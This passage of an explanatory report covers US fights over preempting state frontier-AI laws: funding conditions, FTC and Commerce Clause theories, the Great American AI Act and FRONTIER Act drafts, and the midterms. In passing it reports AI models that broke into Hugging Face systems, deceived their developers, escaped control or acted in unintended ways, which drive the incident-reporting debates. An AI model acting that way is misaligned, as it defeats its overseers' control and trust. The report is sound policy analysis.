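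The original law therefore never took effect. The lawsuit and the Justice Department's support for it gave Colorado legislators one more reason to act, with the June deadline two months away. But they had already postponed the law once, and the governor wanted to get rid of it. Federal pressure is unlikely to work as quickly in a state whose leaders support its AI law.

### Withholding broadband money

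Bullock thinks the order's threat to federal grants is the part most likely to affect what states do. A legislature can ignore a federal opinion about its laws more easily than a loss of federal funding.

The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to extend fast internet service. About $21 billion will be left after states have paid for the networks they plan to build. The order directs the NTIA to make states with onerous AI laws ineligible for this remainder, called non-deployment funding, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

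That last phrase may leave very little of the funding condition. Congress set how the money would be divided among the states and did not mention AI laws. The Supreme Court requires conditions on federal grants to be clear, related to the purpose of the spending, and not coercive. The order tries to show that the condition is related by asserting that a patchwork of AI laws endangers broadband networks. Bullock finds this hard to take seriously, and it is hard to see how requiring OpenAI to publish a safety framework would hinder broadband construction.

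States have won a similar case. After Trump ordered agencies to withhold money from places that limit cooperation with immigration enforcement, the Transportation Department added an immigration condition to its grants. In November 2025, a federal judge in Rhode Island ruled that the condition exceeded the department's authority, was arbitrary, and violated the Constitution's Spending Clause.

A suit over BEAD would be harder to win. Congress exempted the program from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law usually used to challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary. It also allowed courts to overturn decisions under the BEAD statute only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States would have to argue that these limits do not protect an agency acting wholly outside the statute. Courts sometimes accept this argument, but the exception is narrow. Even a state that won might wait years for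 its money.

As far as is publicly known, the NTIA has not yet denied anyone money over an AI law, since it has not issued the rules. They were due by March 11, 2026, but a few days earlier the NTIA announced that it needed more time to review comments (Broadband Breakfast, *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). On April 22 Commerce Secretary Lutnick told a Senate subcommittee that he hoped to finish within two months. A letter published in June by the Office of Rep. McClain Delaney (2026) called the delay itself unlawful, because the statute requires the NTIA to approve each state's plan for both kinds of spending together.

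On September 3 the agency assigned some of the money to a new round of construction for homes and businesses that still lacked service. It left other uses to "subsequent" guidance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*. The next day, in an exchange with state officials, it said this guidance would not come right away (Neenan (2026), *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). By the end of the month, five senators from both parties and an independent were pressing for it (Keith (2026), *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*).

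A delay is a clumsy way to discourage AI laws, because states without any wait as long as California does. Once the NTIA issues a condition, it will most affect small, rural and often Republican states, which need the money more. California and New York can better afford to refuse. California might also take the money and dispute the terms. It did so in November, when it accepted BEAD funding but insisted that it still wanted to enforce its own rules on net neutrality and telephone service, according to Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*.

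The order also directs every agency to consider similar conditions on its discretionary grants. State and local governments receive about a trillion dollars a year in federal grants, more than a quarter of it discretionary. A state that had already passed an objectionable law could keep its grant by signing a binding promise not to enforce the law during the grant period. Under such a promise, developers would still have their duties under SB 53, but the attorney general could not seek penalties during that period. The agencies have no deadline, and some have much more freedom than others in awarding money, so the outcome would differ from grant to grant.

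### Preemption without a federal AI statute

An agency can preempt state law only if Congress has given it authority over the subject. The lack of federal AI rules does not count as a federal decision to leave AI unregulated unless Congress has made that decision in a statute. The voluntary testing system of June 2026 does not preempt state law either, so a developer that gives a model to the NSA may still have to report incidents to California.

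The order's plan for the FCC has this problem. The commission is supposed to consider a national "reporting and disclosure standard" that would displace conflicting state laws, presumably SB 53 and the RAISE Act. But the Communications Act gives the FCC authority over telecommunications, and a language model is not a telecommunications service just because customers reach it over the internet. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said in 2025 that the agency was looking into its powers over AI. Bullock reports that Lawrence Spiwak, a lawyer who strongly supports preemption, studied the same question and concluded that the attempt would be "a Quixotic exercise in futility".

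Courts have also become less willing to accept inventive readings of old statutes. In 2024 the Supreme Court stopped deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of unclear laws, and under the major questions doctrine judges look for clear permission from Congress. Mehra used that doctrine to argue against Biden's reporting duty. The doctrine is a bigger problem for the FCC than for the reporting duty, which relied on section 705 of the Defense Production Act, because that section at least mentions collecting information from companies.

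The FTC has a better starting point. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices in almost every industry, AI included. On July 1, 2026, the commission voted 2-0 to seek comments on a policy statement about what it calls the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026), the reasoning runs as follows:

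1. AI companies represent, openly or by implication, that their systems try to give users what they ask for as accurately as possible.
2. A company that secretly steers its model toward another goal, such as correcting historical injustices, may therefore deceive its customers.
3. Complying with a state law is no defense to a charge of deception under federal law.
4. A state law that requires such deception conflicts with Section 5, so federal law preempts it to that extent.

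Under this interpretation, ordinary errors are not a violation, though lying about how often they occur could be. The FTC cites Colorado's law as its example of a state coercing companies into altering outputs. It has applied the argument to the revised law too, reasoning that a developer might still be liable for discrimination by its customers and adjust its model to protect itself.

The last step is sound in principle, since Section 5 would probably override a state law that ordered a company to deceive its users. But such a law is hard to find. Nothing in SB 24-205 required a false answer, and by the FTC's own account a company can avoid deception by clearly telling users what its model is designed to do. A developer could therefore adjust its system for Colorado, disclose this prominently, and comply with both state and federal law. Arnold & Porter's lawyers suggest that the FTC might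 instead argue obstacle preemption, on the grounds that state pressure makes hidden distortion more likely. That would be an ambitious reading of a general consumer-protection statute, which the FTC has apparently never used to override a state civil rights law.

The proposal may also violate the First Amendment. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) argues that it would have the commission judge which AI answers are accurate enough, and the ACLU (2026) calls it "a thinly veiled attempt to preempt state law". *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026), an opinion article by Keith Fentonmiller in Techdirt, recalls that in 2004 the FTC refused to challenge Fox News over its slogan "Fair and Balanced" because it would have had to judge the news itself. The FTC can answer that it would police only misleading product claims, which the Constitution does not protect.

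Even a final policy statement would not cancel a state law. Companies would learn how the FTC intends to enforce Section 5 and could use the statement as an argument in court.

### The dormant Commerce Clause after *Ross*

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have inferred from this that states may not interfere too much with that commerce, even when Congress has not acted. This rule is called the dormant Commerce Clause. In September 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued for applying it to state AI laws. A developer usually trains one model for the whole country, so a rule made in California or New York affects customers everywhere.

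The Supreme Court rejected a similar complaint in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small enclosures. Since Californians get almost all their pork from other states, farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is invalid merely because it has large practical effects outside the state. Justice Neil Gorsuch explained that the dormant Commerce Clause mainly prohibits states from discriminating against outsiders to benefit local businesses.

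Opponents of state AI laws therefore prefer an older case, *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which concerned an Arizona order requiring cantaloupes grown in the state to be packed there. Under *Pike*, a law that treats in-state and out-of-state businesses alike can still fail if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. This balancing test survived *Ross*, in which the pork producers lost but six of the nine justices wanted to keep some form of it for laws that do not discriminate.

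Neither case helps much against the state frontier laws. California, New York and Illinois apply the same rules to developers wherever they are based, and several of the companies that SB 53 burdens are headquartered in California. The burden is modest, because most of the leading developers were publishing safety frameworks before the state required them. A judge would weigh that burden against the benefit of protecting people from mass injury, and in *Pike* the Court noted that it was not dealing with a safety law. Andreessen Horowitz argues that laws such as the RAISE Act are unlikely to make anyone safer. That may be true, but after *Ross* a judge will hesitate to substitute that prediction for the legislature's.

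Challengers would have a better case if state laws contradicted each other. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Court struck down an Illinois law that required trucks to have curved mudguards. Arkansas required straight ones, so a driver traveling between the two states would have had to change them. The three frontier laws have different deadlines and paperwork, but a developer can comply with all three by meeting the strictest version of each requirement.

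### Compelled disclosure and California's training-data law

The First Amendment limits a state's power to make a company speak as well as its power to silence one. How strictly a court examines a disclosure law depends on what the law makes the company say. A requirement to disclose plain facts about a product generally needs only a reasonable connection to a legitimate purpose, such as preventing deception. Other rules on commercial speech must directly advance a substantial interest. A state that makes a company express an opinion on a disputed subject needs a compelling reason and must use the narrowest means, and it usually loses in court.

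xAI is testing these limits in its suit against California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026. Companies that offer generative AI to Californians have to post a summary of the data they used to train it. The summary must cover, among other things, where the data came from, roughly how much there was, whether it included copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets, but AB 2013 has no such exception.

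The company sued at the end of December 2025, making three main arguments. It said publishing these details would destroy its trade secrets and so take its property without compensation. It also argued that the law forced it to speak and described the required level of detail too vaguely to follow.

In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal declined to suspend the law while the case continued. He accepted that information about training data could be a trade secret, but found that xAI had not shown that its datasets or cleaning methods differed from its competitors' in a way that made them valuable secrets. On speech, he saw nothing in the statute aimed at changing what Grok says, and he doubted that consumers were unable to use facts about training data to judge a model. The ruling is preliminary and rests on a thin factual record, so xAI could do better with more specific evidence. But it suggests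 that courts will not treat every disclosure about AI as forced political speech.

Two rulings from 2024 are more encouraging for opponents of SB 53. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals, which covers California, blocked parts of a law that made social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and extremism. The court thought this forced them to take positions on controversial political questions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it objected to a law that made online businesses assess the risk that their services would expose children to harmful material, because they had to give the state their opinion of other people's speech.

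### How far these theories would reach SB 53

The Justice Department's equal-protection argument does not apply to SB 53, which does not require anyone to consider race or sex. The FTC's theory hardly applies either, because SB 53 does not specify what developers' models should answer, and its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is close to what Section 5 already requires.

The argument against compelled disclosure is the more serious threat to SB 53, but it affects some of the law's duties much more than others. A model's release date, its intended uses and the date of an accident are plain facts. Incident reports also go to the state in confidence, so they do not require a developer to make a public statement it disagrees with. The framework and the summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments require more judgment. A developer that regards AI catastrophe as science fiction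 could argue, citing *NetChoice*, that California is making it discuss the subject in the state's terms.

California has a good answer to that. The Ninth Circuit cases concerned companies' opinions about speech, while SB 53 concerns whether a product could help someone make a weapon or escape its operator's control. The law also lets developers conclude that the risk is low and say so. A court might still strike down the risk summaries, but it could leave the duty to report incidents in place.

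The case would also need a plaintiff. OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53 and Anthropic has welcomed stronger evaluation, so neither is an obvious one. The most likely plaintiff is xAI, which has now sued three states over AI laws, with the Justice Department joining later as it did in Colorado.

The newer proposals in Sacramento would be easier to challenge. Unlike a requirement to publish a framework, the limits on AI research in Becker's SB 27 could slow work at laboratories and data centers in other states. A court applying *Pike* would then weigh that substantial burden against any safety benefits California could show.

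## Why has Congress not set a single national standard?

Congress, unlike the president, can replace state AI laws with a single statute. Its members have tried repeatedly since May 2025, but every attempt has failed or stalled. The first proposals would have stopped states from enforcing their laws but created no federal duties to replace them. Later bills would regulate frontier developers, but members still disagree about how much power the states should give up in return, and President Trump has resisted mandatory rules.

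### The moratorium and the defense bill

In May 2025 the House passed a budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, by a single vote. One clause would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing laws "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems". The mention of automated decisions made the ban very broad. Colorado could not have enforced its law on algorithmic discrimination, and New York City could not have required employers to audit their hiring software. States could have kept laws that made AI easier to adopt, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but Congress offered no federal rules to replace the ones they would have lost.

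Supporters of the ban argued that AI is a national business. Fortune (2025) quoted Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, as saying that AI "doesn't understand state borders" and that Congress should therefore set the rules. But even Moreno was unsure that the ban could get through Senate procedure. Republicans were using reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority instead of first finding 60 votes to end debate, but requires every provision to mainly concern taxes or spending.

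Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. Negotiators later cut the ban to five years, but Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who had worked on that compromise, withdrew her support. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the whole provision.

That count exaggerates the opposition to preemption. The Center for American Progress (2025) argues that the ban failed because of how its drafters adapted it to the budget rules, and that far more than one senator would support blocking state laws. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision and soon promised to try again.

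House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 to block states from enforcing their own AI laws. Steve Scalise, the majority leader, sought support for adding a ban to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. Trump endorsed the idea and called for "one Federal Standard". But Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that the ban's supporters had not released any text, so nobody could say what the standard would require. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the proposal "a poison pill".

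Opponents already had a coalition from the summer, which included 40 state attorneys general and 260 state lawmakers. A letter from the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025) cited a Gallup survey in which 80% of adults, including 79% of Republicans, wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security. The survey is good evidence that the public opposes having no rules, though a strong federal law could satisfy the same people. Congress passed the defense bill without the ban, and Trump turned to his December executive order.

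### Proposals from the White House and the Senate

The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* reports that in March 2026 the White House released the legislative framework the order had called for, as a template for Congress. The framework was meant to override state AI laws that conflicted with the administration's policy, apart from the exceptions listed in the order, and was much less likely to offer strict federal duties in exchange. In June, even after Claude Mythos had alarmed officials, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as skeptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies.

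Blackburn had meanwhile written her own national framework, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. It combined AI regulation with two of her long-standing causes, protecting children online and giving performers control over copies of their voices and faces. These provisions gave more people a reason to support a national law but also added points of disagreement.

Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, first introduced a more modest bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, in 2024. It would have given the government's AI testing institute a permanent basis in law and funded research and test facilities. It relied on voluntary standards and left state laws in place. The House draft of June 2026 incorporated a newer bill of the same name, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*.

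### What the Great American AI Act would require

That House draft, the Great American AI Act, was the first serious attempt to impose federal duties in exchange for limits on state power. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the moratorium, then spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept some preemption. He found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who said that Mythos's hacking abilities had persuaded her to act. On June 4 they published a 269-page discussion draft for comment, which they had not yet introduced as a bill.

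The frontier rules come largely from California's SB 53. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the duties to publish a safety framework and model reports and the deadlines for reporting incidents would closely follow California's, but incident reports would go to CAISI. Penalties could reach $1 million for each day of a violation.

The draft defines an incident more usefully than SB 53 does. A developer would have to report stolen weights or a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, so OpenAI would probably have had to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that the draft omits SB 53's category for models that deceive their developers.

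Large developers would also have to hire private auditors, called independent verification organizations, which would report every six months. Illinois auditors will check whether a company did what it promised. The proposed auditors would also judge whether the promises were enough to reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. CAISI would license the auditors and could revoke a license if an auditor lost its independence or used obsolete methods. In return, people who suffered losses from a model could not sue the auditor that had examined it.

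To do this work, CAISI would become a regulator separate from NIST, with up to $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Its current budget is $10 million or $15 million, depending on the account. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) presents this as the strongest part of the plan. Illinois lets auditors compete for the business of the companies they examine and has no detailed rules to stop the most lenient from winning. The Commerce Department could write such rules. It could also set minimum standards for safety frameworks, which would help with a company like xAI, whose framework satisfies SB 53 only cursorily.

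### What the draft would take from the states

For three years, states could not enforce any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development includes what a developer does before deployment, such as training a model, testing it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release.

States would keep their laws on the deployment and use of AI, along with laws that apply to everyone, such as civil rights, privacy and copyright laws. Injured people could still bring product-liability claims. State attorneys general could choose to receive the confidential federal reports and could enforce the federal rules in court.

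According to a list from Trahan's office, the draft would "federalize" SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois law, which it was modeled on. It would also preempt AB 2013, California's law on disclosing training data, and part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated images, audio and video. Roll Call noted that the draft's text does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

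SB 53 shows what this would mean in practice. Suppose the draft had taken effect on January 1, 2027:

| Part of SB 53 | Until January 1, 2030 | Federal replacement |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety framework** | Lapses | Similar, with minimum standards from Commerce |
| **Report with each new model** | Probably lapses | Similar |
| **Summaries of risk from internal use** | Probably lapse | Confidential reports to CAISI |
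| **Incident reports** | Probably lapse | Same deadlines; no injury needed, but no deception category |
| **Whistleblower protection** | Probably lapses | Covers contractors, but only for reports that someone broke federal AI law |
| **Penalties** | Lapse with the duties | Up to $1 million a day; California can sue |
| **CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster** | Remains | None |

The framework is the clearest case, because it mainly describes how a company tests a model and decides whether to release it. Incident reports are harder to classify, because if a model escaped control after its release, California could argue that its reporting duty concerned deployment, which the draft leaves to the states. The sponsors evidently expect that duty to lapse too, since they list all of SB 53.

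California would gain more than it would lose on incidents and audits, but it would lose some protection for employees. SB 53 protects a safety researcher who warns of a grave danger when no law has been broken, and the federal section would not. The state's other big loss would be the power to respond to new problems. Neither Bauer-Kahan's AB 1 nor Becker's SB 27 could take effect as a rule on model development before 2030, however badly the federal system worked.

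When the three years ended, California could enforce SB 53 again unless Congress had extended the ban.

### Who objected, and why

The sponsors had hoped the draft would satisfy both sides, but at first it satisfied neither. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that groups representing industry, civil society and labor all opposed it. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that the House Democrats' commission on AI thought the draft did not match the scale of the problem. According to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*, that opposition was one reason many observers doubted the draft would get out of committee.

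Much of the criticism concerned the line between development and deployment. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) argues that a developer does all the core safety work before deployment, so a state that can regulate only deployment cannot get a dangerous or biased model fixed. For example, if a hiring tool rejected older applicants because of its training, a state could still punish the employer, but a law requiring the developer to test for age bias before selling the tool might be void. Child-safety advocates similarly worried that a state could require a chatbot to display a warning but perhaps not require its developer to train it differently.

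Bullock doubts that a court would read the word "specifically" as keeping the ban as narrow as its sponsors hope, because no earlier preemption law uses the phrase "specifically regulating" and judges would have no precedent to follow. He considers the draft the best federal framework so far but thinks it would do more harm than good as written. He would accept what he calls one-to-one preemption, in which Congress displaces state rules on transparency, audits and incidents only to the extent that it creates federal ones, and he expects most AI safety advocates would too.

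Others objected to any limit on what states can require. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former Democratic congressman, told Roll Call that the draft would be a "generational mistake" because it would stop state lawmakers from responding to new harms. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to loss of control but said it offered too little to justify preemption. State lawmakers feared they would again lose the power to protect their residents, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026).

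Obernolte and Trahan defended the draft in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that a national standard would protect people in every state, including the many with no frontier law, and let companies know what to expect. Trahan's office added that state enforcement would prevent the federal government from becoming "a single point of failure", and that the three-year limit would force Congress to return to the subject. These are fair answers to the fear of weak enforcement, but they do not help a state that wants a stronger rule than the one Congress chose.

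### The FRONTIER Act

On July 23 the sponsors introduced the frontier part of the draft as a separate bill, backed by three Republicans and three Democrats. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the draft's ban on state rules for "development". Instead, it would bar states from putting "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. It expressly protects state laws on children's safety and on states' own use of AI. California's training-data law would apparently survive, because it has little to do with catastrophic risk. So would SB 53's whistleblower section, because whistleblowing is not one of the three areas.

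The bill is also stricter with developers. It restores the deception category, shortens the ordinary deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours, and requires developers to give the Commerce Department unredacted copies of what they publish. Developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI in three years would need a yearly audit of whether they followed their frameworks. Those that have spent at least $10 billion would also need a licensed verifier to assess their safeguards at least twice a year.

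A model passes the verifier's test if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so the verifier would have to compare, say, faster drug discovery with a small chance of mass death. No agreed method exists for making that comparison, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree.

The preemption clause still has problems, some of them new. It has no end date, and it is unclear whether it covers only new state laws. The Foundation for American Innovation describes it as covering new state laws, which suggests that SB 53 would survive. But the sponsors' guide, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law as targets of the clause.

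A larger problem is that the ban on state rules covers more models than the federal duties do. Developers would have to report only on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Commerce Department could raise that threshold but not lower it. But states could not require such reports for any AI model. Neither level of government could therefore demand an incident report about a model below the threshold, and AB 1's lower threshold could not fill the gap. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models are below the federal threshold.

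The clause could even block mild state laws while allowing severe ones. It does not mention limits on AI research, so California might still be able to cap the computing power a developer uses for research, as SB 27 proposes, but not require accident reports.

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including one that a developer used only internally. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it based on new evidence. The developer could get a hearing and then go to court. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to prison.

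No federal official, including the president, could use any other law to restrict a model on the grounds that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Under these rules, Anthropic would have had a much better chance to contest a shutdown like that of Fable 5. An administration could still try to avoid the rules by giving another reason for its order, such as ordinary export control.

By September the bill had gone no further than its referral to two House committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

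### Where the AI companies stand

The leading companies have generally preferred one national standard to fifty state ones, but they have differed on whether states should wait for it. In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to free developers from state AI laws in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Google also asked for federal preemption, especially of state rules on frontier models. That June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium.

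Anthropic opposed the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in the New York Times that the ban was too blunt and called for a federal transparency standard. Anthropic later endorsed California's SB 53, though it said it would rather have a federal law.

OpenAI moved closer to this position in August 2026, when it asked California to strengthen SB 53. It may still want Congress to preempt the strengthened law, since a company can sincerely support stricter rules and also want to answer to only one government for them.

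The companies' disagreement has also reached elections. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz have funded Leading the Future, a political group that backs candidates who favor a light national framework. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports stronger safeguards.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. They will choose which bills get hearings and votes, so another moratorium that offers nothing in return has little chance. They can also make company executives testify. Lofgren and other senior House Democrats had already written to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX in October to ask about their security and about AI tools that had acted in unintended ways.

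Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, reports that voters in ten states decided more than 40 local measures on data centers and chose limits in all but one, and interprets this as a mandate for AI rules. The votes are better evidence of anger about electricity bills and land use than of support for safety audits, and they show very little about whether voters want Washington or their state to be in charge.

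The president's veto is the main obstacle. Overriding it would take 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Most bills also need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters story, therefore describes any mandatory rules as unlikely while Trump is in office. But it quotes Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, who thinks legislation is much more likely than people expect. Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that Congress has to pass, as Republicans tried to do in 2025, and a serious accident could change Republicans' minds.

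Leading Democrats do not all want the same law:

- **Chuck Schumer**, who is expected to lead the Senate, has put consumers' energy costs among his priorities.
- **Zoe Lofgren**, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, wants rules that also encourage innovation.
- **Abdul El-Sayed**, the senator-elect from Michigan, campaigned for an independent agency to police AI companies.
- **Greg Casar**, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants to ban recursive self-improvement. Reason reported in November that he called this a priority for the next Congress.

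Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act. Her new version would place independent evaluators inside the largest developers and require reports of near misses. The government could order a developer to fix inadequate safeguards, or pause its models, even if no catastrophe were imminent. She also wants the bill to deal with recursive self-improvement, but she has not called for Casar's ban. A ban would be hard to write because developers already use AI to write code and run experiments. Congress would have to decide how much of that work people must still control.

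### Where the parties could agree

The six sponsors of the FRONTIER Act already agree on several measures, including incident reports even when no one is injured, independent audits and a legal procedure for emergencies. Better whistleblower protection should also be possible, since the bill that Bullock considers the best model comes from Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican. More money and expert staff for CAISI would give the administration better technical advice whether or not it accepts new rules for companies.

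A larger deal will still depend on preemption. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) argued in June that preempting state laws would take bipartisan compromise, even though Republicans then controlled Congress. Democrats can now ask for more in exchange. One-to-one preemption looks like the most promising basis for a deal, because it would give companies a single set of frontier rules without voiding state laws on hiring, chatbots or medicine. The sponsors would need to specify which existing state laws they want to displace and let states regulate any model that the federal duties do not cover.

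Trump would then have to either accept the mandatory rules he has rejected or veto the single federal standard he has demanded since 2025, because the only version Congress seems likely to send him would contain those rules. If he vetoes it, the state laws will stay in force, and Smith expects the patchwork to outlast the midterms either way.

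## Would one national regulator oversee advanced AI better than many?

A national regulator would probably examine frontier models better than fifty states could, because the models are the same everywhere and few people know how to evaluate them. But a country that relies on one regulator has no backup if a president, a tight budget or an industry lobby disables it. The cost of complying with many sets of rules is also uncertain, since there is no known measurement of it for the state frontier laws, and those laws are close copies of one another.

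### When local rules are efficient

The economist Wallace Oates set out the standard argument for local choice in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). His decentralization theorem compares local governments that each choose their own level of a public service with a central government that provides the same level everywhere. If the service costs the same either way and its effects stay within each locality, local choice is at least as efficient, and more efficient when people in different places want different things.

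Two hypothetical states of equal size disagree about how strictly to regulate the software landlords use to screen tenants. On a strictness scale from 0 to 10, residents of one state want a 2 and residents of the other want an 8. Suppose each state's dissatisfaction is the square of the distance between the rule it wants and the rule it gets. A national rule set at 5 causes a dissatisfaction of 9 in each state, or 18 in total, compared with zero if each state sets its own rule.

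The result no longer holds when a rule's effects cross state borders. Suppose a rule would require developers to test whether their models could help people make biological weapons. It would cost developers $10 million and prevent $50 million in expected harm nationwide. A state that is home to all the developers, but would suffer only $6 million of the harm, has a reason to reject the rule, even though the country would gain $40 million. Now suppose a stricter rule would cost developers $50 million and prevent $30 million in harm. A state with few developers might bear $1 million of the cost and get $6 million of the benefit, so it would adopt the rule even though the country would be $20 million worse off.

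Spillovers can therefore make state rules too weak as well as too strict, although people who want central oversight usually mention only one. California has about one in nine Americans but several of the leading developers, so by this reasoning it would be expected to regulate them too lightly. The evidence partly fits, since California dropped mandatory audits from SB 53 and Illinois, which has less of the industry to lose, later required them. But New York also softened its law, and three states are too few to test the theory.

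Fu and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, apply similar reasoning to AI. A developer spends a huge sum once to train a model, pays relatively little to serve each additional customer, and sells much the same product everywhere. They therefore think that the case for federal rules is strongest for model development and that states are better placed to regulate uses in areas such as insurance and housing. That seems right if the federal government acts, but without a federal rule on model development, the choice is between an imperfect state rule and no rule.

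### Can one state set policy for everyone?

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, makes a constitutional version of the spillover argument in *A First Principles Resolution to Distribution of AI Policy Authority*. He points out that a developer cannot afford a separate training run for each state, so if California dictates how a developer trains its model, people in Ohio get the Californian model, though they cannot vote for California's legislators. Frazier distinguishes this from the pork case, *Ross*, because a farmer can build new pens for the Californian market, while training a second frontier model is a billion-dollar undertaking. He would leave the regulation of development to Congress and let states regulate use.

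The complaint about consent is serious, but it applies to rules that change the model. The three state frontier laws mainly require developers to publish and report information and, in Illinois, to submit to an audit. None of them prescribes how to train a model, so Ohioans get the same product plus a safety framework they can read. They are also represented in Congress, which can override California's laws. Frazier's argument would be much stronger against Becker's SB 27, the California bill that would limit the computing power developers use for AI research.

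Effects in other states can't by themselves disqualify a state law. The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* is sympathetic to limits on laws with such effects but acknowledges that nearly every digital rule may have them. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* says SB 53 in effect sets a national compliance standard, because companies are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states.

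Fu and Phillips-Robins offer a more useful test of when Congress should restrain an outlier. The state's rule must be unusual and flawed in substance, and it must have a real prospect of becoming the national standard. SB 53 meets the last condition, but it is no longer unusual, since two other states have adopted most of it. Colorado's original AI law arguably met the first two, but other states did not copy it, and Colorado has replaced it. SB 27 could meet all three if California passed it and it worked badly.

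### Where the expertise is

Few people can judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon. The federal government already employs many of the scientists who understand the weapons, and it holds the classified information. Fu and Phillips-Robins argue that federal agencies still need more technical staff but will find it far easier than states to attract them. They cite the FDA's thousands of scientists as an example of what one well-funded agency can recruit.

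Limited state capacity is a weakness of having many regulators. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) note in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* that neither California's law nor New York's gives officials a method for analyzing the incident reports or internal-deployment reports they receive. Three small offices could each struggle with the same document, and they would have to hire from the same few qualified people.

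But this is an argument for a regulator the country does not yet have. CAISI, with its small budget and no permanent director, is nothing like the FDA. In December 2026, Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), questioned whether existing federal agencies have the expertise and coordination to oversee AI (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Butler supports a strong federal law, so a preference for state regulation doesn't explain his doubts.

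A single regulator can also become a bottleneck. Fu and Phillips-Robins warn companies of this and mention the common complaint that the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission slow innovation more than safety requires. A company that wants preemption because it expects lighter rules could end up waiting for one office's permission. The government could avoid some of this delay by centralizing testing and leaving enforcement to the states and sector regulators. A federal laboratory could study a model once and share its findings with them, if federal officials were willing.

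### What do many rulebooks cost?

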